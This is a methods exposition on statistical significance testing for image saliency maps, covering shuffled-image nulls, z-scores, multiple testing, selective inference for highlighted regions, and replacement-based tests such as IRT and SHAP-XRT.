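In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) compared raw entropies across image classifiers trained with a penalty on the number of layers or on the number of channels per layer. They had expected shallow networks to use evidence from all over the image, and entropy did rise with the penalty on layers. But it also rose with the penalty on channels, and only a small trend with depth remained among networks of equal accuracy. A null for each network would help interpret these results. If the heavily penalised networks also produce more diffuse maps for shuffled images, their higher entropy is weak evidence of how they use the arrangement of a real image.

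### Nulls that are not bell-shaped

Suppose 3 of Model A's 200 null values are at least 0.52. The empirical p-value is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 0.02. A normal curve has only 0.003 of its area above a z-score of 2.8, so converting the z-score to a p-value would make the result look about eight times rarer than the empirical p-value does. If the null were normal, about 0.5 of the 200 values would be that high on average, so three suggest that the null has a long upper tail.

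A long upper tail is plausible for the top-three share. On a 4 × 4 grid, the share can't fall below 0.19 but can rise to 1, and an occasional shuffle may produce a high share by leaving the pieces of an object next to each other. A null distribution close to 1 will tend to have a long lower tail instead.

Without any assumption about the shape, a z-score guarantees very little. Cantelli's inequality states that the probability of a value at least z standard deviations above the mean is at most

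1 / (1 + z²)

For z = 2.8 this is 0.11. The normal curve's 0.003 therefore comes mostly from the assumption that the null is normal.

Percentiles avoid the assumption that the null values follow a normal curve. Model A's value is above 98.5% of its null values, which means the same thing whatever the null's shape. For a familiar scale, one can convert the p-value of 0.02 to a z-score of 2.1, which would have this p-value under a normal curve.

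Another option is a robust z-score, which replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the null values from their own median:

z = (T − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the null is normal. Suppose the nine null values are 0.33, 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37, 0.38, 0.39, 0.40 and 0.76, and the observed value is 0.52. The one extreme value inflates the standard deviation to 0.13, so the ordinary z-score is 0.8. The median is 0.37 and the MAD is 0.02, so the robust z-score is 5.1. But one of the nine shuffles exceeded 0.52, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2. The robust z-score describes the distance from a typical shuffle well, but it does not reflect the tail, which determines the p-value.

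With 200 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or 0.005, which may be much too high for a result that no shuffle reaches. Leaving out the added ones causes the opposite error. Phipson and Smyth show that if one uses b/B as the p-value and calls results up to a threshold α significant, the true false-positive rate is

(⌊αB⌋ + 1) / (B + 1)

where the brackets mean rounding down. For a threshold of 0.05 this is 9.5% with 20 shuffles, almost twice the intended rate, and 5.5% with 200.

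### One image or the average image

With many images, a z-score can describe either a single image or the mean over all of them. Suppose that over 400 images the top-three share is on average 0.01 higher than the image's own null mean, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 from image to image. The standard error of the mean is 0.05/√400 = 0.0025, so

z = 0.01 / 0.0025 = 4

This is strong evidence that the average difference isn't zero, but it doesn't mean that a typical image is four standard deviations from its null. For a single image, a difference of 0.01 is only 0.2 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, about 42% of the images are less focused than their null mean.

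The opposite mistake is to divide the average difference by 0.05, get 0.2, and conclude that there is no effect. The two z-scores measure different things, and only the one for the mean grows with the number of images. With 1,600 images, the z-score for the mean would be 8, although the maps would be no more focused.

A large sample also makes small faults in the null statistically significant. If the seams between shuffled cells lower the top-three share by 0.005 on average, that alone gives a z-score of 2 with 400 images. The standard error assumes that the images are independent, but 400 frames from ten videos contain much less information than 400 separate photographs.

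A permutation test can cover the whole dataset at once by averaging the top-three shares of one shuffled version of every image and repeating this B times. The B averages form a null distribution for the observed average, and they are usually closer to a normal curve than the values for single images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that most attribution studies go image by image and lack such dataset-level tests. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare the combined rankings of three models.

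*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) tested 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, with 256 images from each. It scored maps with measures such as occlusion tests rather than focus. For each image, the researchers compared the score of the method's map with that of a map of random numbers. They couldn't assume that the differences were normally distributed, so they used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and compares the rank totals of the positive and negative ones. For differences of 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02, the ranks are 3, 1 and 2, so the positive total is 5 and the negative total is 1.

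This test assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero when there is no effect, which may not hold for shuffled images. If an image's null distribution has a long upper tail, more than half of its values are typically below the mean. A map that is no different from its shuffles would then fall below the null mean more often than above it. The permutation test on averages doesn't have this problem.

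Gevaert and colleagues also report the share of images on which one method beats another, which shows the size of an effect better than a p-value does. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's scores over several reference images, beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet photographs by most measures. On MNIST, it lost to DeepLIFT on most images by almost every measure, even though it takes more computation.

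### Many tests and many statistics

If the saliency maps of 500 images don't differ in focus from those of their shuffles, about 25 images will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so a paper could show the six most striking even though there is no effect. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/500 = 0.0001. A p-value that low requires at least 9,999 shuffles per image, or about 5 million saliency maps in total.

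The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the first k as significant. But with 200 shuffles no p-value is below 0.005, so at least 50 of the 500 images would have to reach that minimum before any counted as significant.

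A third approach converts every original and shuffled value to a z-score for its own image, counting the original as one of the 201 values. For each round of shuffling, it keeps only the largest z-score among the 500 images. An image whose original z-score exceeds all 200 of these maxima has a p-value of 1/201, already corrected for testing 500 images. This takes only 100,000 shuffled maps, but images with long-tailed null distributions can dominate the maxima and make it harder for other images to reach significance.

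Choosing the statistic after seeing the results is also a form of multiple testing, but harder for a reader to detect. Suppose a 4 × 4 map C has one cell with a share of 0.40 and fifteen with 0.04, while map D has three cells with 0.20 and thirteen with about 0.031:

| Statistic | Map C | Map D | More focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-one share | 0.40 | 0.20 | C |
| Top-three share | 0.48 | 0.60 | D |
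| Entropy | 2.30 | 2.36 | C |
| Gini coefficient | 0.34 | 0.41 | D |

Someone who wanted either map to win could find a reasonable statistic for it.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares six attribution methods on six networks. The paper's own method had the lowest entropy on every network but ranked in the middle by the Gini coefficient. On ResNet-101, another method, Guided Integrated Gradients, was the least focused of the six by entropy and the second most focused by the Gini coefficient.

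Part of this disagreement may arise because the paper computed the entropy from greyscale pictures and the Gini coefficient from a different rendering. If a map has negative scores, its zeros probably become mid-grey in the picture, so every unimportant pixel gets a substantial share of the total. This would explain why the methods with signed scores all had entropies above 99.6% of the maximum. Taking the absolute values of the scores first avoids the problem.

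The simplest protection is to fix the statistic, the value of k and the direction beforehand. Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study to choose measures, and used 64 images for theirs. They kept measures that ranked the methods consistently from image to image and didn't duplicate each other. The final test should use different images. An experimenter who wants several statistics can compute all of them for every shuffle, keep the most extreme result from each shuffle, and compare the most extreme observed result with those.

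### Dividing by the wrong spread

Standardising can reverse a result, as a study of language models shows. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) searched a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, for features that are more active in philosophical answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?" than in recipes or car repair instructions.

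One study calculated the difference in average activation between two groups of texts for each of about 32,000 features. To rank the features, it standardised each difference by subtracting the mean difference over all features and dividing by the standard deviation. The standardised statistic was unsuitable for a permutation test because it looked larger under random labels than under the real ones.

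An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 100 features, and with the real labels 20 of them differ by 10 and the rest by 0. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the largest standardised difference is 2. With random labels, one feature differs by 0.5 by chance and the rest by 0. The standard deviation is then 0.05, and the largest standardised difference is 9.9. The real effect is 20 times as large, but it also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

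Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used the raw difference for the test. In each of 200 permutations, they assigned the texts to groups at random and recorded the largest difference over all the features. Taking the largest difference also corrects for the number of features. These maxima averaged 1.43. The maximum for the real groups was 31.55, and no permutation reached it, so p is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

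The 95% interval reported with the null mean, 0.60 to 3.34, must be the range of the null values, since an interval for the mean of 200 values would be about 14 times narrower. It extends 1.91 above the mean but only 0.83 below it, so the null is clearly skewed. The null may also be too narrow, because the texts came from only 40 prompts, 100 texts per prompt, and texts from the same prompt resemble each other. Shuffling whole prompts would account for this, but it probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because the real maximum is 22 times the null mean.

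The same problem arises for saliency maps if one standardises a map's brightest cell by the mean and standard deviation of its own cells. A 4 × 4 map with fifteen equal cells and one brighter cell gets √15, or 3.9, however small the difference. Map D, with three cells that each hold 20% of the total, gets only 2.1. The z-score in the worked example avoids this problem because its standard deviation comes from the shuffles.

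Even a correct z-score is a poor way to rank models. Suppose one model's top-three share is 0.02 above its null mean, with a null standard deviation of 0.005, while another's is 0.15 above, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Their z-scores are 4 and 2.5, but shuffling reduces the second model's focus by more than seven times as much. The first model has the higher z-score because its null maps vary less, perhaps because its attribution method averages out more noise.

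A significant result for one model but not for another doesn't show that the models differ. In the worked example, A's difference from its null exceeds B's by 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11. If the two sets of shuffles are independent, the standard deviation of this gap is √(0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.064, so its z-score is only 1.7. One photograph is therefore weak evidence that A's focus depends more on the arrangement than B's does. A better test would use the average gap over many photographs.

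### What to report

A reader needs the following to interpret a focus z-score:

- the model, attribution method, images and class, and how the scores became shares
- the type of shuffle, the grid, and the number of shuffles per image
- the formula for the statistic, including k or the definition of neighbours, and whether the experimenter chose it beforehand
- the observed value, the null mean and standard deviation, and some percentiles if the null is skewed
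- the empirical p-value with b and B, and whether the test was one-sided
- whether the z-score concerns single images or their mean, and how many independent images there were
- the number of images, statistics and grids tried, and the correction for multiple tests

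## Can a highlighted region be given a valid p-value?

A z-score for focus describes a whole saliency map, but a doctor who sees a bright patch on a brain scan wants to know about that patch. A valid p-value for one patch is hard to compute because the same scan is used both to choose the patch and to test it.

### Selection bias

Suppose an image is pure noise, divided into 100 patches whose average brightnesses are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A patch chosen beforehand has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.64, but the brightest of the 100 exceeds it in 99.4% of images. If we test the brightest patch as though we had chosen it beforehand, we will therefore get p < 0.05 in 99.4% of images.

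A tumour classifier that responds to bright spots introduces selection bias, because the region it highlights will tend to look unusual even in a healthy scan.

The usual remedy is to choose the hypothesis using one half of the data and test it on the other. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023), in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, point out that splitting reduces statistical power and doesn't work for a single case. A patient's scan can't be divided into two independent samples of the same region.

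### Conditioning on the selected region

Selective inference uses all the data, but it compares the result only with other data that would have led to the same choice. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, applied it to saliency maps. They start from two images, a query X from the patient and a reference from a healthy person:

X = s + ε, X′ = s′ + ε′

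The signals s and s′ are fixed but unknown. The noise is normal and independent from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation σ that one knows or can estimate from other data. The map comes from CAM, a predecessor of Grad-CAM, and the region M contains every pixel that scores at least a threshold τ. They test two null hypotheses:

- **Mean null:** s and s′ have the same average over M.
- **Global null:** s and s′ are equal at every pixel in M.

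For the mean null, the statistic T is the difference between the two images' average brightness in M. If M had been fixed in advance, T would be normal with mean 0 and variance 2σ²/|M|, where |M| is the number of pixels in the region. Using that distribution anyway gives the naive p-value. The selective p-value is

p = P(|T| ≥ |T observed|, given the same region M and the same remaining data)

The "remaining data" are everything in the two images apart from T. With them fixed, the images can vary in only one way. When T rises by 1, every pixel in M gains ½ in the query and loses ½ in the reference. An algorithm varies T and records the values for which CAM selects exactly the same region. It can find the exact end points of these ranges because convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling (which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood) are all piecewise linear. The null distribution is the normal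 curve restricted to the recorded values.

For example, measure T in null standard deviations and suppose it is 2, while the same region comes out only when T is between 1.8 and 3. The naive p-value is 0.046. With Φ for the area under the normal curve to the left of a value, the selective one is

(Φ(3) − Φ(2)) / (Φ(3) − Φ(1.8)) = 0.0214 / 0.0346 = 0.62

so a value of 2 is ordinary among images that would have produced this region. A strong signal can still be significant. If T is 4 and the region stays the same from 1.8 to 6, the selective p-value is 0.0009.

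When the null hypothesis and the noise model are both true, the selective p-value falls below 0.05 in exactly 5% of the cases where that region is highlighted.

### False positives and power

Miwa and colleagues trained a network on brain scans with and without tumours and kept about 50 of each kind for demonstrations. For one tumour-free scan, the highlighted region had a naive p-value of 0.00 and a selective p-value of 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00. Under the global null, another tumour-free scan had a naive p-value of 0.03 and a selective p-value of 0.46, while a scan with a tumour had a selective p-value of 0.0015. These are individual examples, so they don't provide an error rate for real scans.

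Miwa and colleagues estimated the error rates by simulating 1,000 pairs of pure noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, and testing at the 5% level. The selective test kept the false positive rate under control for both null hypotheses, but the naive test did not. To measure power, they added a signal of 1 to 4 noise standard deviations to a randomly placed region in 1,000 images of 256 pixels. The selective test detected the signal more often than either of the two valid alternatives at every signal strength.

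One of those alternatives was a Bonferroni correction for every region that could have been selected. An image with 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible regions, so the naive p-value would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹ to be significant.

The other was over-conditioning, which requires both the region and the on/off state of every unit in the network to stay the same. This is easier to compute but can discard most of the evidence. In the example with T = 4, suppose the on/off pattern stays the same only for T between 3.9 and 4.1. The p-value then rises from 0.0009 to 0.40, because the comparison now includes only images nearly identical to the observed one.

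Avoiding over-conditioning requires searching the whole line, which takes many runs of the network. In their work on bounded p-values, Shiraishi and colleagues reduce the number of runs by calculating the highest and lowest p-values still possible at each point of the search. The search can stop once both are on the same side of 0.05.

### Extensions to transformers and pathology slides

The piecewise linear shortcut doesn't work for vision transformers because their attention weights involve exponentials. Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, instead compute the attention map at many points along the line, taking smaller steps where the region is about to change. They prove that the error in the p-value vanishes as the steps shrink and the search covers more of the line, if it is known how steeply the attention scores can change.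 In practice they estimate this steepness with rules of thumb, so the p-value is approximate.

Their null hypothesis is that the average signal inside the highlighted region equals the average outside it, so it doesn't need a reference image. For a tumour-free brain scan, the naive p-value was 0.000 and the selective one 0.801.

In their simulations, a permutation test also produced too many false positives. This happens if one shuffles the pixels but keeps the region fixed, because the region was chosen for its high attention in the original image, not in the shuffled ones. Rerunning the model on every shuffled image and finding a new region each time would account for this selection. The test would then be valid for independent noise, but not for real images, whose neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

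Researchers have since extended selective inference to graph networks, in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025), and to time series, in Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues' *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (2026). The Python package *si4onnx* (2025) supports such tests for deep learning models.

In September 2026, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues applied the idea to pathology slides in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*. These slides are so large that a classifier processes them as thousands of small patches. The method tests whether a patch with high attention differs from normal tissue. Because normal tissue varies a lot, the reference is the most central of the k normal patches most similar to the one being tested.

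This adds a second selection. Choosing a similar reference tends to make the difference smaller, while choosing a patch for its high attention may make it larger, so the naive p-value could be too high or too low. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore condition on both choices. They let the set of k neighbours change along the line as long as the final reference stays the same, which preserves some power. The test controlled false positives on synthetic data and data made from handwritten digits.

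### What the selective p-value is about

A small selective p-value indicates that the image content in the region differs from the reference. It doesn't show that the model relied on that content, because the model only chooses the region and its class score doesn't appear in T.

The guarantee would also hold for a network with random weights, or for a rule that marks the brightest pixels without using a network. If such a rule happened to mark a tumour, the p-value could be tiny. Conversely, a classifier may depend entirely on the tumour region but recognise it by its texture. If the tumour is as bright on average as the healthy tissue in the reference, the null hypothesis of equal means is true and there is no difference for the test to detect.

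A tumour-free scan doesn't make the null hypothesis true either. Healthy people's brains differ, so s and s′ will rarely have exactly the same average over a region, and will almost never be equal at every pixel. If σ covers only the scanner's noise, a sensitive enough test will reject the null for healthy patients too. If σ also covers the variation between healthy people, the noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel, because anatomical differences span neighbouring pixels. Shiraishi and colleagues' transformer test allows for correlated noise, with its variance estimated from 100 tumour-free scans, but still assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

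The same applies to pathology. Hashimoto and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two patches have identical signals. Rejecting it shows that a patch differs from one normal patch, but the difference may not be due to disease.

### Replacing the region and watching the output

Testing whether a model relies on a region requires changing the region and observing the output. An occlusion test does this but doesn't establish how large a drop to expect from occluding an unimportant region. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) supply a null distribution by replacing the region with plausible alternative content.

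Their null hypothesis is that the model's output for the real image is no higher than expected if the region's content had been drawn at random from a distribution Q, given the rest of the image. They don't test whether the output is independent of the region, because the output is a fixed function of all the pixels. Almost any change to a region alters the output at least slightly, so independence would always be false.

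The Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) works as follows:

1. Compute the model's output for the real image.
2. Draw new content for the region from Q, leave the rest of the image unchanged, and compute the output again.
3. Repeat step 2 K times and calculate the empirical p-value.
4. Do the same for every other region, and correct for the number of tests.

The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) is a faster version that draws only one replacement per region. It records the difference z between the real output and the new one. For an unimportant region, z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The test selects every region with z of at least c, where c is the smallest threshold that satisfies

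(1 + number of regions with z ≤ −c) / (number of regions with z ≥ c) ≤ α

and α is the target false discovery rate. With α = 0.2 the denominator must be at least 5, so the test can't select anything in a single image with fewer than five regions. Researchers therefore have to pool regions from many images.

Burns and colleagues simulated both tests with α = 0.2. The neural network had 25 input features. The other model had 100 features in pairs, and its output jumped only if both features in a pair were large. The one-sided tests gave these results:

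| Features | Model | IRT: false discovery rate | IRT: power | OSFT: false discovery rate | OSFT: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Independent | Jumps | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Jumps | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

The false discovery rate stayed below or very close to the target, but power ranged from nearly 100% to zero. Q was exactly right by construction in these simulations, but for photographs it has to come from a trained generator.

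#### Dependence on the generator

Burns and colleagues applied the OSFT to Inception v3 and 50 ImageNet photographs, using an inpainting network to fill each region with plausible background. The test selected 72 of the 222 regions they had outlined by hand. In a photograph of two impalas, it selected only the one on the right, while LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model around the image, selected only the one on the left. Replacing the left impala hardly changed the class probability, so Inception v3 apparently didn't depend on the region LIME selected.

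In another photograph, replacing an airship lowered its class probability from 0.970 to 0.052. But the test also selected an arbitrary piece of sky, and replacing it lowered the probability to 0.811, probably because the inpainted sky looked unrealistic. Shifting automatically chosen regions by a single pixel also changed which ones the test selected. Any two of the resulting selections had about 75% of their combined regions in common.

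A generator can also hide a classifier's real reliance on a feature. One example is the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. If we cut out one patch of snow, a good inpainting network will fill the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. The classifier's output stays the same, so the test doesn't select the patch. To detect the reliance, we would have to replace the whole background with something other than snow.

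The OSFT's formal guarantee puts no useful limit on the false discovery rate for the photographs. The test controls the rate at α if all the differences are independent. If only the images are independent, and each has up to N regions, the bound rises to Nα. The 50 photographs had 222 regions, so at least one photograph had five or more, and the bound is at least 5 × 0.2 = 100%. The simulations suggest that the real rate is much lower, but they used a perfect Q.

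Miwa and colleagues also object that choosing the regions by hand or with an object detector brings back selection bias. Testing only the brightest region of a saliency map would do the same. Testing every cell of a grid fixed in advance avoids this bias but requires more tests.

### Shapley values and conditional independence

The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the model's output when the region is revealed, over all possible sets of other regions that may already be visible. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, show that each of these changes is related to a hypothesis test. For a region j and a set C of visible regions, the null hypothesis is

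f(C and j visible) has the same distribution as f(C visible)

where f is the output, between 0 and 1, and a generator fills in everything hidden, given what is visible. The test draws an output with j visible, draws K outputs with j hidden, and computes the empirical p-value. The p-value is valid for any model and any statistic of the output, provided the generator draws from the true conditional distribution. If C contains every region except j, the test is the same as the IRT for a single region.

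The test can detect reliance on snow because C can be smaller. One can hide all the snow, leave the animal visible, then reveal one patch of snow.

Let γ be the average rise in the output when j is revealed. A rise can't exceed 1, so γ is at most the probability that the output rises at all. With one draw per statistic, it follows that

expected p ≤ (1 + K(1 − γ)) / (K + 1) = 1 − γK/(K + 1)

With K = 99, this bound falls to 0.05 only when γ reaches about 0.96. At γ = 0.5 the bound is about 0.5, which is too large to be useful. The p-value itself can still be small when γ is small, because γ measures the size of an effect and p measures how reliably it stands out from the random variation in the hidden regions. For example, if revealing a region reliably raises the output from about 0.5 to about 0.6, no null draw will reach the observed output and p will be 0.01.

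This contrast becomes extreme in a variant that takes more draws and uses the average of L outputs as each statistic. As L grows, p approaches 1/(K + 1) for any positive γ, however small.

Teneggi and colleagues illustrate the link with photographs of blood smears, in which a ResNet-18 detects cells infected with malaria. They divided each image into quadrants. When only one quadrant contained an infected cell, its Shapley value was about 1 and all its p-values were about 0. When two quadrants did, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. Only half the null hypotheses for each were rejected, those where the other infected quadrant was hidden, because a second infected cell adds nothing once one is visible.

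Teneggi and colleagues test all sets C at once by combining the p-values into one. For a Shapley value φ, the expected value of the combined p-value is at most 2(1 − φK/(K + 1)). When φ = 0.5, this bound is about 1, so the Shapley value alone is not enough to show that the quadrant matters, although it clearly does.

In this example they filled hidden quadrants with an average over the training images instead of drawing from the conditional distribution. The theorem doesn't cover this common practice. A fixed filling also removes the random variation, so the test's p-value could only be 1/(K + 1) or 1.

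The number of sets is also an obstacle. With four quadrants, each quadrant has 8 possible sets of other quadrants. Each cell of a 4 × 4 grid has 32,768 possible sets of other cells, and each cell of a 7 × 7 grid has about 280 trillion. Testing one set chosen in advance takes little computation, because K = 19 is enough to reach a p-value of 0.05.

### Decoys

The OSFT takes its selection rule from knockoffs, artificial copies of features that preserve the correlations between them and serve as controls. *DANCE* (2020) uses a related idea to improve saliency maps. It creates decoys, slightly altered images that leave the network's internal representation almost unchanged, and combines their maps into one. This reduced noise and made the maps more coherent for VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs. The decoys don't provide a null distribution for the region, so the method doesn't produce a p-value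 or an error rate.

| Method | Null hypothesis | What is resampled | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective inference | The region's content matches a reference or its surroundings | Nothing; the image varies along a line | Normal noise of known or separately estimated variance | Many runs of the model per region |
| IRT | The output is no higher than with the region replaced | The region's content, K times | Realistic replacements; regions fixed beforehand | K replacements and model runs per region |
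| OSFT | Same as IRT | The region's content, once | Same as IRT, plus independent differences | One replacement and model run per region |
| SHAP-XRT | Revealing the region doesn't change the distribution of the output | All hidden regions | Draws from the true conditional distribution | K + 1 draws per set C; 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for n regions |
| Decoys | None | The whole image, slightly | Decoys keep the network's internal representation | One optimisation and one map per decoy |
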